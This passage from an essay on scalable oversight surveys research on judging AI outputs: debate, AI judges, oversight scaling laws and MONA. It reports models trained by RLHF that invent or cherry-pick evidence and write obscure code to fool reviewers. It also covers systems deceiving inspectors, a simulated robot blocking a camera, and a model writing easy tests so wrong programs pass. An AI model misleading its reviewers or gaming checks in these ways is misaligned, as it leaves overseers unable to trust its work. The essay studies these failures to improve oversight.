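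In the third step, AI systems look for flaws that people can then confirm. Leike cites an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. He notes that the model was no better than people at the task and that the task was not hard for them, so the result is weak evidence about whether critiques would help people review work beyond their own ability.

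Leike also describes cases where evaluation is harder. Buyers of nutritional supplements usually have no laboratory, so they can only take the product and see how they feel, and many poor products stay on the market. Reviewing a program may be harder than writing one if the reviewer suspects a hidden attack and so cannot safely run the code. The electricity plan has the same difficulty, because the only complete test is to carry it out.

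### The objections and the replies

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks much of the disagreement is about how easy verification is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that delegation is "fundamentally viable" if Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is right that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth doubts that it is, because ordinary household goods often have flaws their buyers never noticed. If people cannot tell that a chair or a keyboard is badly designed, they may also miss flaws in research.

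One reply is that a buyer who misses some flaws in a refrigerator is still much better off buying it than building one. This is a good defence of delegation in general, but a weaker one of adopting an unfamiliar plan. The government already has a conventional plan, so it needs to judge the system's proposal accurately enough to tell which plan is better, whether or not judging the proposal is easier than inventing it. A flaw that nobody notices can lead the government to choose the worse plan.

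A second reply is that the judge can reject anything that isn't clearly good. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. A customer who receives a baffling program can still send it back and ask for a simpler one. Leike himself would reject code that relies on a number being prime if the system can't provide evidence that it is, even though the number may be prime. This approach protects the judge from some bad proposals, but it also rejects good ones whose merits nobody can demonstrate, and unfamiliar strategies are especially likely to be among them.

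A third reply is that people need only recognise a flaw once another system points it out. If a critic claimed that the neighbour's exports collapse in dry years, officials could check this against rainfall and trade records within a day. Such a claim is as useful as a suggested refutation in chess. But confirming that no serious flaw remains is much harder, and some objections are themselves hard to judge, such as a warning that a hostile party will govern the neighbour in 2041.

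Yudkowsky makes a stronger objection in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website that he last updated in 2025. He argues that people can't inspect a powerful AI system's output and establish that its consequences will be good, because the system considers options they don't see and the output's effects depend on a world they only partly understand. He compares this to a thirteenth-century reader receiving a correct design for an air conditioner. The reader could study every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered yet.

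This argument is persuasive about inspection but leaves out testing, since the reader could build the machine and feel the air. Yudkowsky also claims that if people can fully understand the effects of a system's actions in advance, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. This is too broad as a claim about checking, because a simple program can verify a formal proof it could never have found. But the proof checker has an exact standard, while the electricity plan has none and cannot easily be tested, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans of this kind.

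He adds that a system which understands its situation can choose outputs to deceive the people who inspect them. Strategies can also fool reviewers without deliberate deception. A commenter in the forum thread *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also selects ones that fool the reviewer. This is the optimizer's curse applied to human judgement, and researchers have measured it.

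### When approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether this makes models more accurate or only more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or programs written to solve coding problems. The researchers already knew which were correct.

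Training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but in the reading task the trained model sometimes invented evidence or chose it selectively. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the simple tests a reviewer was likely to try.

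The effect on a reviewer can be large. Suppose half of 1,000 proposals are bad, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. About 31% of the accepted proposals are bad. If training raises the acceptance rate for bad proposals to 64%, that share rises to about 42%, although the proposals are no worse than before.

The reviewers had little time, and the models were much weaker than current ones, so the exact increases are weak evidence about experts who spend months on a plan. The mechanism still applies whenever training rewards approval and reviewers make predictable mistakes. A government that trained planning systems on officials' ratings would have the same problem and would discover it much later.

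### Setting two systems against each other

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Advocates of this method hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that researchers should build prototypes of such methods and measure how well they work.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger system in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a strong language model read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

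| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging given what Wen and colleagues found when no opponent was present. But the judges were mainly handicapped by not having read the story, and a genuine quotation can often make up for that. With the electricity plan, there is no text containing the answer for debaters to quote.

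Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using weaker language models as judges. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters' advantage was skill. The results from these skill-based tasks are more relevant to an unfamiliar move, because the expert and the engine can see the same board.

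*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, with ratings like those used in chess. It estimates the overseer's chance of success when the stronger system is 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which the stronger side would win about 91% of ordinary games.

| Contest | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
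|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, but it succeeded only about half the time, which is a poor basis for an irreversible decision. The estimates come from particular games and models, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

Using AI systems as judges has another weakness. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Approval of the electricity plan by three AI systems may therefore be little stronger evidence than approval by one, and the same may be true of agreement between two Go programs that both learned from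 self-play.

People's existing beliefs also make judging harder. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people with differing views to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Their judgements were about 10% more accurate with two opposing AI advisers than with a single adviser. These claims are closer to a policy dispute than a story is, but the researchers still chose ones whose truth they could establish.

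Debate also has a theoretical problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that the honest debater cannot locate, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial remedy. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability instead of finding the exact error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than its opponent, provided that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A long plan may fail this condition if it relies on a hundred steps that each look almost certain.

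### Rewarding only steps the overseer expects to be good

The methods above try to improve the judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead change what the system learns from the judge, in *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for everything that follows. At step $t$, it favours the action that leads to the highest expected value of

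$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds the overseer's approval of the action:

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $A$ is the overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful action $a_t$ will be in situation $s_t$. The overseer may think many years ahead, but the system gets no extra credit if the action later proves useful in a way the overseer didn't expect.

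Suppose the electricity system can start in three ways. The scores below are invented, and the immediate reward is zero in each case.

| First step | Overseer's expectation | Measured result later | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build conventional power stations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Build cables to the neighbour | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Change how the grid counts power cuts | 2 | 12 | −5 |

If the system could practise in a simulator, ordinary training would teach it to change how power cuts are counted, because the reported number would fall. MONA would teach it to build conventional power stations. This avoids the exploit, but the system also gives up the best option, the cables, because the overseer underrates them. If professionals had trained a Go program this way in 2015, it might never have learned the early corner invasion.

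Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that wrong programs passed. In the second, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched, but it learned to block the camera so it could push in more. In the third, which involved loan applications, a model could hide information in one step for use in the next. MONA prevented the exploits in all three, but the tasks took only a few steps, and the researchers knew each exploit in advance.

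The method doesn't prevent a system from fooling the overseer within a single step, as Wen and colleagues' models did. It also depends on keeping approval separate from results. If the overseer raises the score of any step that has led to good measurements before, the overseer will also eventually approve the change to the count of power cuts. The overseer should ask why a step worked before approving it again.

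The government can more easily reduce the loss of good strategies when it can run a small trial. A trial with one cable might raise the overseer's expectation for the cable plan from 3 to 8, and the system would then learn to recommend it. When no trial is possible, officials must decide whether the unfamiliar plan's possible advantage is worth giving up the protection.

### Questions with known answers

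Nearly all these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know. The researchers withhold the answer or the text from the judge, or use a judge who lacks the necessary skill, then count how often the judge is right. This is a sensible start, since measuring accuracy requires a standard, but it tests whether a weak judge can recover an answer that better-informed people accept. A judge who rejects a mistake that the experts share will be marked wrong, as with the expert panel in the sepsis experiment.

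Games offer a way to test judges on answers that experts would not accept. Researchers could take chess endings that a tablebase has solved, choose winning moves whose purpose grandmasters cannot see, and mix them with moves that look just as strange but turn a win into a draw or a loss. Two engines could then argue about each move in front of a club player who cannot consult the tablebase. The results would show how often debate leads the player to accept the sound moves and how often the bad ones.

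Even good results would not transfer directly to the electricity plan, because chess debaters can show the judge a line of play that anyone can follow on the board, while people debating the plan have to argue about what a foreign government will do. A closer test would use decisions whose results arrive within a year or two, such as where a city puts new bus routes, and would record the judges' verdicts before anyone knows the outcome. A city with two equally suitable districts could randomly assign the system's plan to one and the conventional plan to the other, so that the results of both can be observed.
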